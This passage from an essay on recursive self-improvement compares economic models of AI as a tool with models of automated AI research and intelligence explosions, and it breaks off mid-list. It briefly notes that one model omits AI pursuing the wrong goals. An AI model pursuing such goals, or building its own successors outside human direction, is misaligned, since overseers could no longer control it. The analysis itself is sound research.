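# Recursive Self-Improvement and the Limits of Economic Models of AI as a Tool

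## AI as a tool, and AI that improves AI

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to make more capable AI. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in the 1960s, long before any machine could take part in it. AI companies now practise a partial form of it every day. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them. It is not yet known whether this will accelerate AI progress, or whether the acceleration could sustain itself.

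Most economists who estimate AI's effect on output treat AI as a tool. In this view, people choose the work, AI makes part of it cheaper, and the rest of the work limits the gain. This view fits tractors and spreadsheets well, but it may fit less well when AI makes invention cheaper, especially the invention of better AI.

### Tasks and tools

Economists usually describe a tool with a task model, in which output comes from many tasks, each done by people or machines. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives the example of a farm whose harvest requires tilling the soil and picking the crop. Farmers have always had to till, but they once did it by hand, later with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. In the paper's model, a farmer gives a task to a machine as soon as the machine does it more cheaply than a worker.

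Automation means that a machine performs a task a person used to perform. Suppose a worker tills a hectare for $100. The farmer switches to a tractor when its cost per hectare falls to $100, but saves nothing at first because the two methods cost the same. The saving comes later, as better tractors bring the cost down to $30 while the worker's cost barely changes. Jones and Tonetti find that the main benefit of automation comes from moving work from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines.

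Augmentation means that AI raises the output of people who still choose and direct the work. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a worker or research team. The same use of AI can be both automation and augmentation. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, Jones (2025) described giving an OpenAI model a problem in growth theory that had taken a couple of hours at the whiteboard that morning. The model returned the right answer in five minutes. It automated the derivation and augmented Jones, who had picked the problem and could tell that the answer was right.

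How much the farm gains from cheap tilling depends on what tilling can replace. Tractors and workers are substitutes within the task of tilling, since more of one makes up for less of the other. Tilling and picking are complements: more tilled land is of little use if nobody picks the crop. The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how easily one input replaces another. If a is the amount of tilling, b the amount of picking, and both matter equally, a standard formula for output is

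Y = [½·a^((σ−1)/σ) + ½·b^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

which becomes the square root of a·b when σ is exactly one. Start with one unit of each task, so that output is also one, and let machines multiply tilling by ten. Output rises to 4.3 if σ is 2, to 3.2 if σ is 1, and to only 1.8 if σ is 0.5. Make tilling unlimited and free, and output in the last case still never passes 2, whereas in the other two it has no ceiling.

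Picking is then a weak link, or bottleneck, which means it limits total output however cheap the other tasks become. The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of development on this idea in 1993. He named it after the O-rings, the rubber seals that turned brittle in the cold and caused the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) uses the same example to explain why a huge improvement in one part of the economy may raise total output very little. Jones and Tonetti likewise set σ below one across tasks.

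### Ideas and the people who find them

In growth theory, living standards rise over the long run because people find new ideas, such as the tractor. Unlike other goods, ideas are non-rival, which means any number of people can use one at the same time. Jones points out that a country needs a million computers to equip a million workers, but a single new idea can serve them all. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, and the growth of that stock depends on how many people are searching for new ones.

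Charles Jones turned this reasoning into an equation in 1995. It is an idea production function, which gives the rate of technological progress from research effort and the existing level of technology:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology. Economists usually track it through total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. The left side, dA/dt, is the speed at which A rises, L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is the productivity of each. The argument depends mostly on the two remaining symbols, for which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the customary nicknames. λ (lambda), which is at most one, represents "stepping on toes", where researchers duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number less than doubles progress. With λ at 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as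 many researchers. β (beta), which is above zero, represents "fishing out", where people find the easy ideas first and later ones take more effort.

The exponents are elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one percent change in another, so one percent more researchers raises dA/dt by λ percent. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ · L^λ · A^(−β). If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of technology halves the growth rate.

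Steady growth therefore needs a growing supply of researchers. For the growth rate to stay constant, L^λ must rise as fast as A^β, so technology must grow λ/β times as fast as the research force. The ratio λ/β, written r, is called the returns to research. It is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 0.5, a research force growing at 4 percent a year sustains technological growth of 2 percent. Economists call such models semi-endogenous, and *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) restates their main result that population growth ultimately drives long-run growth, while saving and the intensity of research mostly affect the level of income.

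For most of history, better technology did increase the supply of researchers. It supported more people, and more people found more ideas. Kremer, in other work from 1993, found that growth had been roughly proportional to population size. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews the argument that this loop ran until the demographic transition around 1900, after which population no longer rose in step with output. A rich country can move more of its people into research, but it cannot expand its population on demand, and each new scientist takes decades to raise and train.

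When output rises, firms spend part of their income on more machines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that this has not set off runaway growth so far because machines have always needed human labour to complement them, and eventually there are too few people to work with the growing stock of machines. AI that could replace researchers would change this, because, as *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) observes, computing power per person can grow, unlike the number of human brains per person.

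Research on AI can also increase the amount of labour available for research. Ord writes the quantity of AI labour as L = C · A, where C is the stock of computing power and A is now the efficiency with which AI uses it, so a better algorithm raises L. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI research were fully automated, even today's pace of efficiency gains would enlarge the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Whether this feedback is strong enough to overcome the fishing-out effect and make growth explosive depends on the sizes of λ and β.

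### How companies make AI

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, divides the work at AI companies into two broad kinds in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*. Engineers write code, set up infrastructure and oversee training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next.

Both kinds of work use a great deal of computing, which goes into experiments, training and inference. Experiments test whether a change to the data or the algorithm helps. Training produces the finished model in a run that can take three months or more. Inference is the running of a trained model, whether to answer a customer or to write code for the next model. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments and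 only 10 percent into final training runs. Another of their sources puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of training a model. They found no public figure for inference used in research, an important gap because spending on that inference is in effect the wage bill for AI systems that do research.

A company can make its models more capable by using more computing power or by finding better algorithms. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when a given level of capability requires less computing power. One rough gauge is the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, on its basic measure of text prediction. According to Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic progress cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Software gains also feed back quickly because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, as Chan and colleagues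 note, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

### Good's argument

Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, published a first version of the argument in 1962. Good (1962) suggested that once people could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a "baby Newton", they could educate it, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. The better-known version, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".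 Good thought it would, more probably than not, be built within the twentieth century (reproduced at organism.earth).

The weak step is "unquestionably", because even if each machine can design a better one, the improvements may be small. If the first redesign brings a 10 percent improvement, the next 5 percent, the next 2.5 percent and so on, the machines never become more than about 21 percent better than the first. Cunningham and colleagues make the general objection that diminishing returns, or a shortage of some other input, could prevent an explosion even after AI has taken over all of AI research.

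The argument depends on what Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra thinking ability an AI gets by using its present ability to improve itself. The paper gives reasons to expect either a low or a high return. Many problems in computer science demand exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, and if AI design is like that, self-improvement will peter out. However, evolution does not seem to have needed exponentially more effort for each large gain in the intelligence of human ancestors. Humans have also never been able to use the gains from agriculture or science to give themselves faster neurons or bigger brains, so their record of growth may be a poor guide to what an AI could do. Yudkowsky concedes that the evolutionary comparison is loose, and none of these arguments provides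 a numerical estimate of the return.

### Three shapes of growth

Small differences in the return lead to very different growth paths. Suppose AI capability, on some agreed scale, takes two years to double for the first time. The table shows how many years it takes to reach various multiples of its starting level.

| Level reached | Sub-exponential: each doubling takes twice as long as the last | Exponential: every doubling takes two years | Singular: each doubling takes half as long as the last |
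|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 times | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 times | 14 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 16 times | 30 | 8 | 3.75 |
| 1,024 times | 2,046 | 20 | 3.996 |

Jones's equation yields the sub-exponential column when β is 1 and the number of researchers is constant. The singular column is an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985 and that Ord retells. If AI does the work of making computers faster, each doubling of computer speed doubles the speed of the researchers and halves the wait for the next doubling. The waits of two years, one year, half a year and so on add up to four years, when the calculated speed becomes infinite. Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date is called singular, and its most common form is called hyperbolic. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Growth can also be faster than any exponential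 without reaching infinity at a finite date.

### What "recursive self-improvement" means

The term "recursive self-improvement" is newer than Good's argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised it from 2001 onwards and plausibly coined it, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Writers now use it in different ways, which Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham sorted in a note for METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI. Some people, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, apply it whenever a model's capabilities help to improve models. The researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. In Anthropic's essay, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reserve it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy.

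The meaning of "recursive self-improvement" varies even in discussions of a single company, Anthropic. In a May report on the company's research plans, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) used the term for AI that helps speed up AI research. In June, Anthropic's essay used it for full autonomy and said the company was "not there yet". That same month, Clark distinguished a "maximalist" version, in which AI designs its successor alone, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI companies compounds. Cunningham's survey, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), quotes both the essay and Clark. A headline saying that recursive self-improvement has begun can therefore be plainly true or plainly false, depending on how the writer defines the term.

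Cunningham and colleagues respond by dropping the phrase as a technical term. They ask instead whether acceleration would be self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips. This is separate from autonomy. AI could do all the research while progress slowed because ideas had become too hard to find, and progress could accelerate while people still did part of the work. They also distinguish automation from "automatability", the point at which AI could match human researchers at equal cost, since companies might keep employing people after that.

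The meaning of "intelligence explosion" is no more settled. Cunningham and colleagues define it as capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Chan and colleagues define it as a dramatic acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. A burst of progress that later levelled off would meet the second definition but not the first.

Below, "recursive self-improvement" has Ord's broad sense of AI contributing to the making of more capable AI, whether or not progress then accelerates. "Self-sustaining acceleration" keeps the meaning Cunningham and colleagues gave it. An intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration that greatly increases AI capabilities in a short time. A software intelligence explosion is one that comes from better algorithms alone, with the stock of chips fixed.

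## Growth forecasts that treat AI as a tool

An economist can turn the task model into a growth forecast by estimating how much of the economy's work AI will make cheaper, and by how much. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, circulated an influential forecast of this kind that year. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) estimates that AI will add less than a tenth of a percentage point to annual productivity growth over ten years. Some people who build AI, by contrast, expect the whole economy to grow by 10 percent a year or more.

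### Acemoglu's four numbers

The calculation starts from the share of output that comes from tasks "exposed" to AI, meaning tasks on which AI could save a worker a good deal of time. Acemoglu used 20 percent. Many exposed tasks are not worth automating, because the AI system would cost more than it saved. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, trace Acemoglu's figure for the share worth automating to a study of computer vision, which has unusually good data on costs. At the prices of the time, US firms would have profited from automating 23 percent of the suitable tasks. Multiplying the two shares gives 4.6 percent of the economy.

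For the saving on each task, Acemoglu averaged two studies. Analysts who used ChatGPT became 40 percent more productive in one, and customer-service workers with an AI assistant became 14 percent more productive in the other, which gives an average of 27 percent. Acemoglu left out a third study, in which programmers gained 56 percent, because its task was too narrowly defined. The saving applies only to labour, and labour accounts for 53.5 percent of the value of exposed work, according to MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, which lists all four inputs. The overall cost of an automated task therefore falls by about 14 percent. Multiplying everything together gives

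0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066,

a rise in total factor productivity of 0.66 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

Acemoglu's preferred figure is slightly lower still, because most of the early studies measured easy tasks, where the context is clear and someone can check the answer, and he expects AI to save less on hard ones. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, gives his estimate as a productivity gain of roughly 0.55 percent over the decade, with about 5 percent of tasks profitably automated. GDP would rise by more than productivity because firms would also invest in new equipment. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts the GDP rise at 1.1 to 1.6 percent over ten years.

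### Why he could multiply

It may seem odd that four numbers can describe the effect of AI on a whole economy. The justification is a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose a set of tasks accounts for 5 percent of an economy's costs, and AI makes those tasks 14 percent cheaper. The economy can now make everything it made before with 0.7 percent fewer resources, and it can use the freed workers and machines to make something else. Hulten proved that in an efficient, competitive economy this is the whole effect, as long as the changes are small. In symbols,

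change in ln(TFP) ≈ s₁·π₁ + s₂·π₂ + …,

where TFP is total factor productivity, s is each task's share of GDP and π is its proportional cost saving. The theorem works because, in a competitive market, what firms spend on a task reflects how much a little more of it would add to output. An economist who knows the spending does not need to know how the tasks fit together.

The farm in the previous section shows what "small" means here. Tilling and picking each account for half the value of the harvest. If machines provide 10 percent more tilling, Hulten's theorem predicts 4.9 percent more output, and the exact answer is between 4.8 and 4.9 percent whether σ is 0.5, 1 or 2. If machines provide ten times as much tilling, the theorem predicts that output will be 3.2 times as high, which is right when σ is 1, far too high when σ is 0.5, and too low when σ is 2.

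The theorem overstates the gain from large changes if the other tasks are weak links. With σ below one, as Jones and Tonetti assume, an exact calculation from Acemoglu's inputs would give a slightly lower answer than his, so the approximation would not explain why his answer is low, though people sometimes blame it.

### The same formula with other inputs

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the formula and got an answer ten times as high, 0.68 percentage points a year. They took exposure to be 60 percent, from a study that rated the abilities a job requires instead of its individual tasks. They raised the share of tasks worth automating from 23 percent to around 50 percent, the level it would reach within the decade if computing costs kept falling by about 22 percent a year. They also put the programmers back into the average, which raised the saving per task to 40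 percent. Using the lowest and highest values they found in the literature, they got a range from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, provides a later set of inputs. It has three scenarios for the years to 2030, and its categories match the earlier ones only roughly. It states cost savings in logarithms, so 0.80 means costs fall by 55 percent. The MIT Stone Center converted the results to annual rates.

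| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek and colleagues, modest | Korinek and colleagues, substantial | Korinek and colleagues, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work exposed | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that worth automating | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Saving on each task | 27% | 40% | 0.30 (log) | 0.45 (log) | 0.80 (log) |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
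| Extra productivity growth, points a year | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 2.10 |

Acemoglu differs from Aghion and Bunel by at most a factor of three on any one input, and that largest gap is over exposure. Because the inputs are multiplied together, their errors multiply too, and an economist who is somewhat more optimistic about each input ends up much more optimistic about the result. I would not read much into the second digit of any of these estimates.

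### Where the limit comes from

Even the extreme scenario adds only about two percentage points to annual growth, which suggests that the result depends on the form of the calculation as well as the inputs.

One assumption in the formula is that the list of tasks is fixed, so AI makes existing work cheaper but creates no new kinds of work or product. Acemoglu does not think this is true of technology in general. According to Lichtenberg, Acemoglu thinks AI will complement people mainly by creating new tasks, and gives the example of podcasts, which greatly expanded the demand for news. The forecast omits such gains because nobody knows yet what the new tasks will be. It also omits AI's prediction of protein structures, a scientific advance whose economic value is hard to guess.

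The formula also assumes that the cost of each task falls once, by a modest amount. But as with the farmer's tractor, most of the benefit of automation comes later, while the machines keep improving. An estimate based on how much a chatbot helped workers in 2023 therefore misses most of the later benefit.

The gain is then a one-time rise in the level of productivity. Growth is faster while firms adopt AI and returns to its old rate afterwards. Aghion and Bunel think earlier technologies had the same effect. In Europe, labour productivity grew by 1.8 percent a year before the First World War, by 3.1 percent from 1921 to 1932 as factories adopted electricity, and by 1.4 percent over the next six years. American growth also rose as computers and the internet spread, then fell. Depression and financial crisis account for some of the later slowdowns, so the comparison is loose, but neither technology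 left growth permanently higher.

Over ten years, a one-time gain is hard to distinguish from something much larger. Suppose an economy would grow by 2 percent a year without AI, and AI adds 0.68 percentage points to that rate during the first decade. The table compares the economy's size with what it would have been without AI, under different assumptions about growth after that decade.

| Years from now | Growth returns to 2 percent after ten years | Growth stays at 2.68 percent | Growth rises by another 0.68 points every decade |
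|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.07 times | 1.07 times | 1.07 times |
| 50 | 1.07 times | 1.39 times | 2.7 times |
| 100 | 1.07 times | 1.94 times | 36 times |

A forecast that is exactly right about the first decade could therefore be badly wrong about the century.

The columns differ mainly in research, and the remaining assumption is that AI does not speed it up. Aghion and Bunel say they count only AI's effect on the production of goods and services. They expect AI to help produce ideas as well, which they think would permanently raise the growth rate, but they do not estimate by how much. They therefore suggest that their estimate of 0.68 may be a lower bound, although they also warn that weak competition among AI suppliers could reduce the gain.

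### Tool World and Agent World

A report for RAND, an American research organisation, tried to measure how much depends on treating AI as a tool. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, compares a "Tool World", in which AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", in which AI systems can replace workers and researchers entirely. The two start from the same economy in 2025 and run to 2045. Output in each is

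Tool World: Y = K^α · (A·L)^(1−α)

Agent World: Y = K^α · [A·(L + ω·N)]^(1−α)

where K is capital, A is technology, L is the number of human workers and α is 0.35. N is the number of AI agents, and each does the work of ω people, somewhere between one and ten. The plus sign makes agents perfect substitutes for people. Their number depends on the stock of computing hardware, which the economy can enlarge by investing more of its output, while the price of computing falls by 15 percent a year. In Tool World the only labour is human, and the population grows by 0.5 to 0.7 percent a year.

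In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher between 10 and 90 percent more productive, while in Agent World, AI systems work as additional researchers, each at least as productive as a person. Sytsma acknowledges that many of these values are guesses, and so draws them at random from wide ranges and runs the model 1,000 times.

In the model, the economy grows by 1.8 percent a year without AI. Growth averages 2.0 percent in Tool World and 5.8 percent in Agent World, and by 2045 Agent World's GDP is on average 3.55 times as large as Tool World's. A minority of runs with explosive growth pulls that average up. Agent World's median growth rate is 4.6 percent, which over twenty years would make its economy only about 1.65 times the size of Tool World's. In 2 percent of the runs, Agent World does worse because its agents are few and inefficient. The number of agents that a unit of computing can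 support affects the outcome more than anything else in the model.

These results are not evidence that Agent World is coming. Sytsma notes that Agent World's faster growth is unsurprising, since Tool World has a population bottleneck by definition. The model of Agent World also leaves out unemployment, political resistance and AI that pursues the wrong goals.

Still, I find the Tool World result informative. There, AI makes researchers up to 90 percent more productive, but growth rises by only 0.2 percentage points. Ideas get harder to find, so a single boost to human researchers wears off, whereas Agent World keeps adding AI researchers. When AI agents make up less than a quarter of the research workforce, growth is only marginally faster than in Tool World, but when they make up more than 90 percent, it is over 15 percentage points a year faster by 2045. The exact threshold depends on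 Sytsma's assumptions, but the result gives some reason to doubt that full automation would have a small effect just because partial automation does.

### Was the estimate only about 2024?

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia who also advises Anthropic, thinks Acemoglu described the AI of 2024 reasonably well. But he objects that the estimate did not allow for the progress AI has made since, or for the feedback from AI helping to develop better AI (Phillips and Korinek 2026, notes to the podcast *Will AI transform economic growth?*).

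An economist can address the first complaint by updating the inputs. Aghion and Bunel did this when they let computing costs fall, and Korinek's own extreme scenario yields thirty times Acemoglu's annual figure from almost the same formula. The complaint about feedback is more serious because the formula has no term for research, so no choice of exposure or cost saving will make the growth rate rise over time. Whether that omission matters in practice depends on how strong the feedback is.

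In June 2026, according to Lichtenberg, Acemoglu agreed that automation could in principle bring huge productivity gains, but said this would require "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of the mental work people do). He doubted that AGI was near, because current models handle context and judgement poorly.

More recently, Acemoglu has questioned the kind of intelligence that AI companies are building. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) reproduces a series of questions he posted in October. He calls AI potentially "very important and transformative" and grants that current models have impressive capabilities. But he suspects that the methods used to obtain those capabilities produce "distorted intelligence", which becomes more likely to malfunction as people demand more of it. If he is right, models would be too unreliable to take over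 many tasks from people, however well they do on tests.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend modest forecasts without assuming that AI will stop improving. They call AI a "normal technology", comparable to electricity. UMass Amherst's *AI as Normal Technology with Arvind Narayanan* summarises their prediction that the effects of advanced AI will unfold slowly even if they are transformative.

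*AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of a method from the products that people build with it and from the spread of those products. Narayanan gives the example of language models, which are a method, and an AI code editor, which is a product based on that method. Some individuals then start using the editor to make simple apps, and much later people may adapt their habits to software made for one person. A better model speeds up only the start of this sequence. Narayanan also points to a large gap between models and products, since a model's test score does not show whether products built on it are useful.

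Electricity is an example of the delay. Aghion and Bunel describe how early factories kept their machines lined up along a central shaft, as water-powered mills had done, even after electric power became available. The large gains came about thirty years after the invention, when each machine had its own small motor and owners could rearrange the factory. AI may be going through a similar period. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, found that most American firms used AI lightly or not at all, although adoption was growing quickly.

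Some economists share this view but expect a great deal from the technology. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, and cite OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. But they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a baseline. That is far above Acemoglu's forecast, so slow diffusion does not by itself imply a negligible gain.

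I think the case for slow diffusion is strong for hospitals, schools and most ordinary firms, but weaker for the companies that make AI, which can use a new model immediately. Feedback in AI research could therefore begin long before the rest of the economy adapts, even if its effect on GDP comes late.

The task formula remains useful for checking forecasts that AI will bring rapid growth while remaining a tool. If AI were worth using on every task in the economy and cut the labour cost of each by 40 percent, Aghion and Bunel's labour share would imply a productivity gain of about 23 percent, or roughly 2 percent a year over a decade. Growth of 10 percent a year would require something else, such as AI that does whole jobs without people or a large and continuing increase in the pace of invention.

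## How automating research can make growth explosive

As long as people do the research, technology can keep growing at a steady rate only if the number of researchers keeps rising. AI could remove this limit, because a more efficient AI system provides more research effort on the same chips. Growth then accelerates if the extra effort more than makes up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

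### A fixed number of researchers

Jones's equation is

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β),

where λ allows for duplicated work and β for ideas getting harder to find. If the number of researchers, L, stays the same, the solution is

A(t)^β = A(0)^β + β · δ · L^λ · t,

so A^β rises by the same amount every year. Technology never stops improving, but each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the one before, and the growth rate sinks towards zero.

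The slowdown would be severe for the economy as a whole. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) cite an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that r, the returns to research, is about one third. If λ is one, this makes β three. If technology is growing by 2 percent a year when the number of researchers stops rising, then under the equation it takes 117 years to double, compared with 35 years at a steady 2 percent. The next doubling takes more than 900 years.

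### AI in place of human researchers

Now suppose AI does all the research on AI. Research labour is then L = C · A, the stock of computing power times the efficiency with which AI uses it, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^λ · A^(1−β) = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β).

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β). If the stock of chips stays the same, the growth rate rises with A whenever λ is greater than β, or equivalently, whenever r = λ/β is greater than one.

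Suppose efficiency doubles. The same chips now run twice as many AI researchers, who together get 2^λ times as much done. But ideas have become harder to find, so a one percent improvement now takes 2^β times as much work. If λ is larger than β, that improvement takes less time than it did before the doubling.

Ord points out that Solomonoff and the roboticist Hans Moravec made the same substitution much earlier, for AI that speeds up the design of computers. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. His r and the one here are different numbers, but they pass one at the same point.)

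Cunningham and colleagues extend the condition to any number of feedback loops. They trace each path by which better algorithms speed up the search for still better ones, multiply the elasticities along it, and add up the results. Progress accelerates if the total exceeds one. In the equation above, existing algorithms affect the search directly with an elasticity of 1 − β, and through the supply of AI labour with an elasticity of λ.

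The table shows how many years each doubling of efficiency takes for three values of r, if λ is one and the first doubling takes a year.

| Doubling | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Second | 1.35 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Third | 1.81 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Fourth | 2.44 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Fifth | 3.28 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Tenth | 14.5 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| All ten together | 53.5 | 10 | 6.3 |

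When r is 0.7, progress slows even though AI does all the research. The feedback still matters a great deal, because a fixed number of human researchers starting at the same pace would need nearly 12,000 years to double AI's efficiency ten times, an increase of about a thousandfold.

When r is 1.2, the waits shrink so fast that all of them, however many there are, add up to 9.2 years. In general, if λ exceeds β, the equation reaches infinity after

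1 / [(λ − β) · g] years,

where g is the growth rate at the start. So r settles whether progress accelerates, but λ and the starting pace also affect how soon. If λ is 0.5 and r is still 1.2, the 9.2 years become 17.8.

Human population once grew in this accelerating way. Its doublings since the year 0 took roughly 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years, according to Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025). Forethought also expects r to fall below one eventually in any real system, as the system nears some physical limit, which would make the acceleration only the early part of an S-shaped curve.

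Read strictly, the equation describes AI becoming cheaper to run but not more intelligent, because A measures efficiency. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion and regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. A harder objection to answer is that the equation adds all research labour together as a single quantity. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that, on this assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model.

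### Partial and complete automation

The economic theory of automated research goes back to *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017), which applied the task model to the production of ideas. In its model, research consists of many tasks, such as finding data, solving equations and running experiments. Machines do some of them and people do the rest, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below one.

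Suppose machines take over some research tasks and automation then stops. Ideas arrive faster at first. As the economy grows, firms can afford more machines for the automated tasks, but the extra machines add less and less because people still have to do the other tasks. In the long run, technology is more advanced than it would have been but grows no faster, so the gain is one-time, as in the task formula.

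Continued automation can sustain growth without making it explosive. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, which has the same effect as a growing number of researchers. With σ at 0.5, effective research effort grows at twice the rate at which the human tasks disappear. If machines took over 3 percent of the remaining tasks a year and β were three, technology would grow at a steady 2 percent a year with no increase in the number of researchers.

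Complete automation is different. The stock of machines, K, now replaces researchers in the equation:

dA/dt = K · A^(1−β).

Better technology raises output, firms invest part of the output in more machines, and the machines find better technology. Aghion and colleagues proved that A reaches infinity at a finite date if β is below one. Since λ is one in this equation, the condition is again that r exceeds one, but here the extra research effort comes from investment rather than better algorithms. Fully automating goods production has a milder effect if technology keeps improving at its usual pace. The growth rate then rises without bound but is finite at every date.

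They also considered an economy in which σ is exactly one, so that scarce tasks slow growth but never cap it. There an explosion does not require complete automation. Let x be the share of goods tasks that machines do, y the share of research tasks that machines do, and s the percentage by which one percent better technology raises output directly. The condition is

γ = [s / (1 − x)] · [y / β] > 1.

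A 1 percent improvement in technology eventually raises the stock of machines by s/(1 − x) percent, because the extra output pays for machines that produce still more output. A 1 percent increase in the stock of machines eventually improves technology by y/β percent. If the product of s/(1 − x) and y/β exceeds one, each round of feedback produces a bigger gain than the one before.

The condition was right, but the published proof contained an error, which Philip Trammell found and corrected. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones 2026) presents a simpler proof that ChatGPT 5.2 Pro produced when Jones gave it the problem. The main step is to measure machines by K^(1−x) and technology by A^β. In those units, each grows only because of the other, which makes it fairly easy to show that growth explodes when γ, the product of the two effects, exceeds one.

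Aghion and colleagues give an example in which x, y and β are all one half. If s is one, γ is two, and growth explodes while people still do half of all tasks. But a β of one half is very optimistic. With a β of three, which fits the estimate by Bloom and colleagues, γ falls to one third, and machines would have to do more than three quarters of the tasks in both production and research for growth to explode.

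Even fully automating research might not make growth explosive if new ideas become too hard to find. Research may have slowed partly because each generation of scientists has more to learn before reaching the frontier. An AI that could absorb far more knowledge than a person would avoid this problem. But if people have already found the easiest ideas, AI will also have only harder ones left to find.

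### Automating production and automating research

Aghion and colleagues find different results for goods and for ideas. Trammell and Korinek compare the two more fully and conclude that automating production is the more reliable way to speed up growth.

If machines can do all the work in production, they can build more machines, and the supply of workers no longer limits output. Suppose each machine can build one more in a year, which doubles their number. If technology improves until each can build two, their number triples in a year. The growth rate therefore keeps rising as technology improves, even if ideas arrive no faster than they do now.

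Natural resources could slow this process, but they account for less than 5 percent of output. In a version of the model where land has a fixed 5 percent share of output and machines account for the rest, each percentage point of annual technological progress supports 20 percent annual growth. When capital has a one-third share, as it does today, the same progress supports 1.5 percent growth.

Automating research has a less certain effect if production still needs people. Output then rises only as technology makes those people more productive. The number of machines available for research rises in step with output, so research effort is proportional to A times the number of workers. Growth then accelerates only if r exceeds one. If r is one third, automated research could not sustain even steady growth with a constant population. If the population grew by 1 percent a year, automating research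 would raise the long-run growth of technology from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year.

In the short run, however, research could grow rapidly before a shortage of people to build chips held it back. Trammell and Korinek estimate that, if AI software used computing as efficiently as the brain does, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world, and this capacity has been doubling about every ten months. Before that shortage slowed research, AI might invent the machines needed to automate production, which would make the acceleration permanent.

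They also give several reasons why r might be higher for AI than it has been for people:

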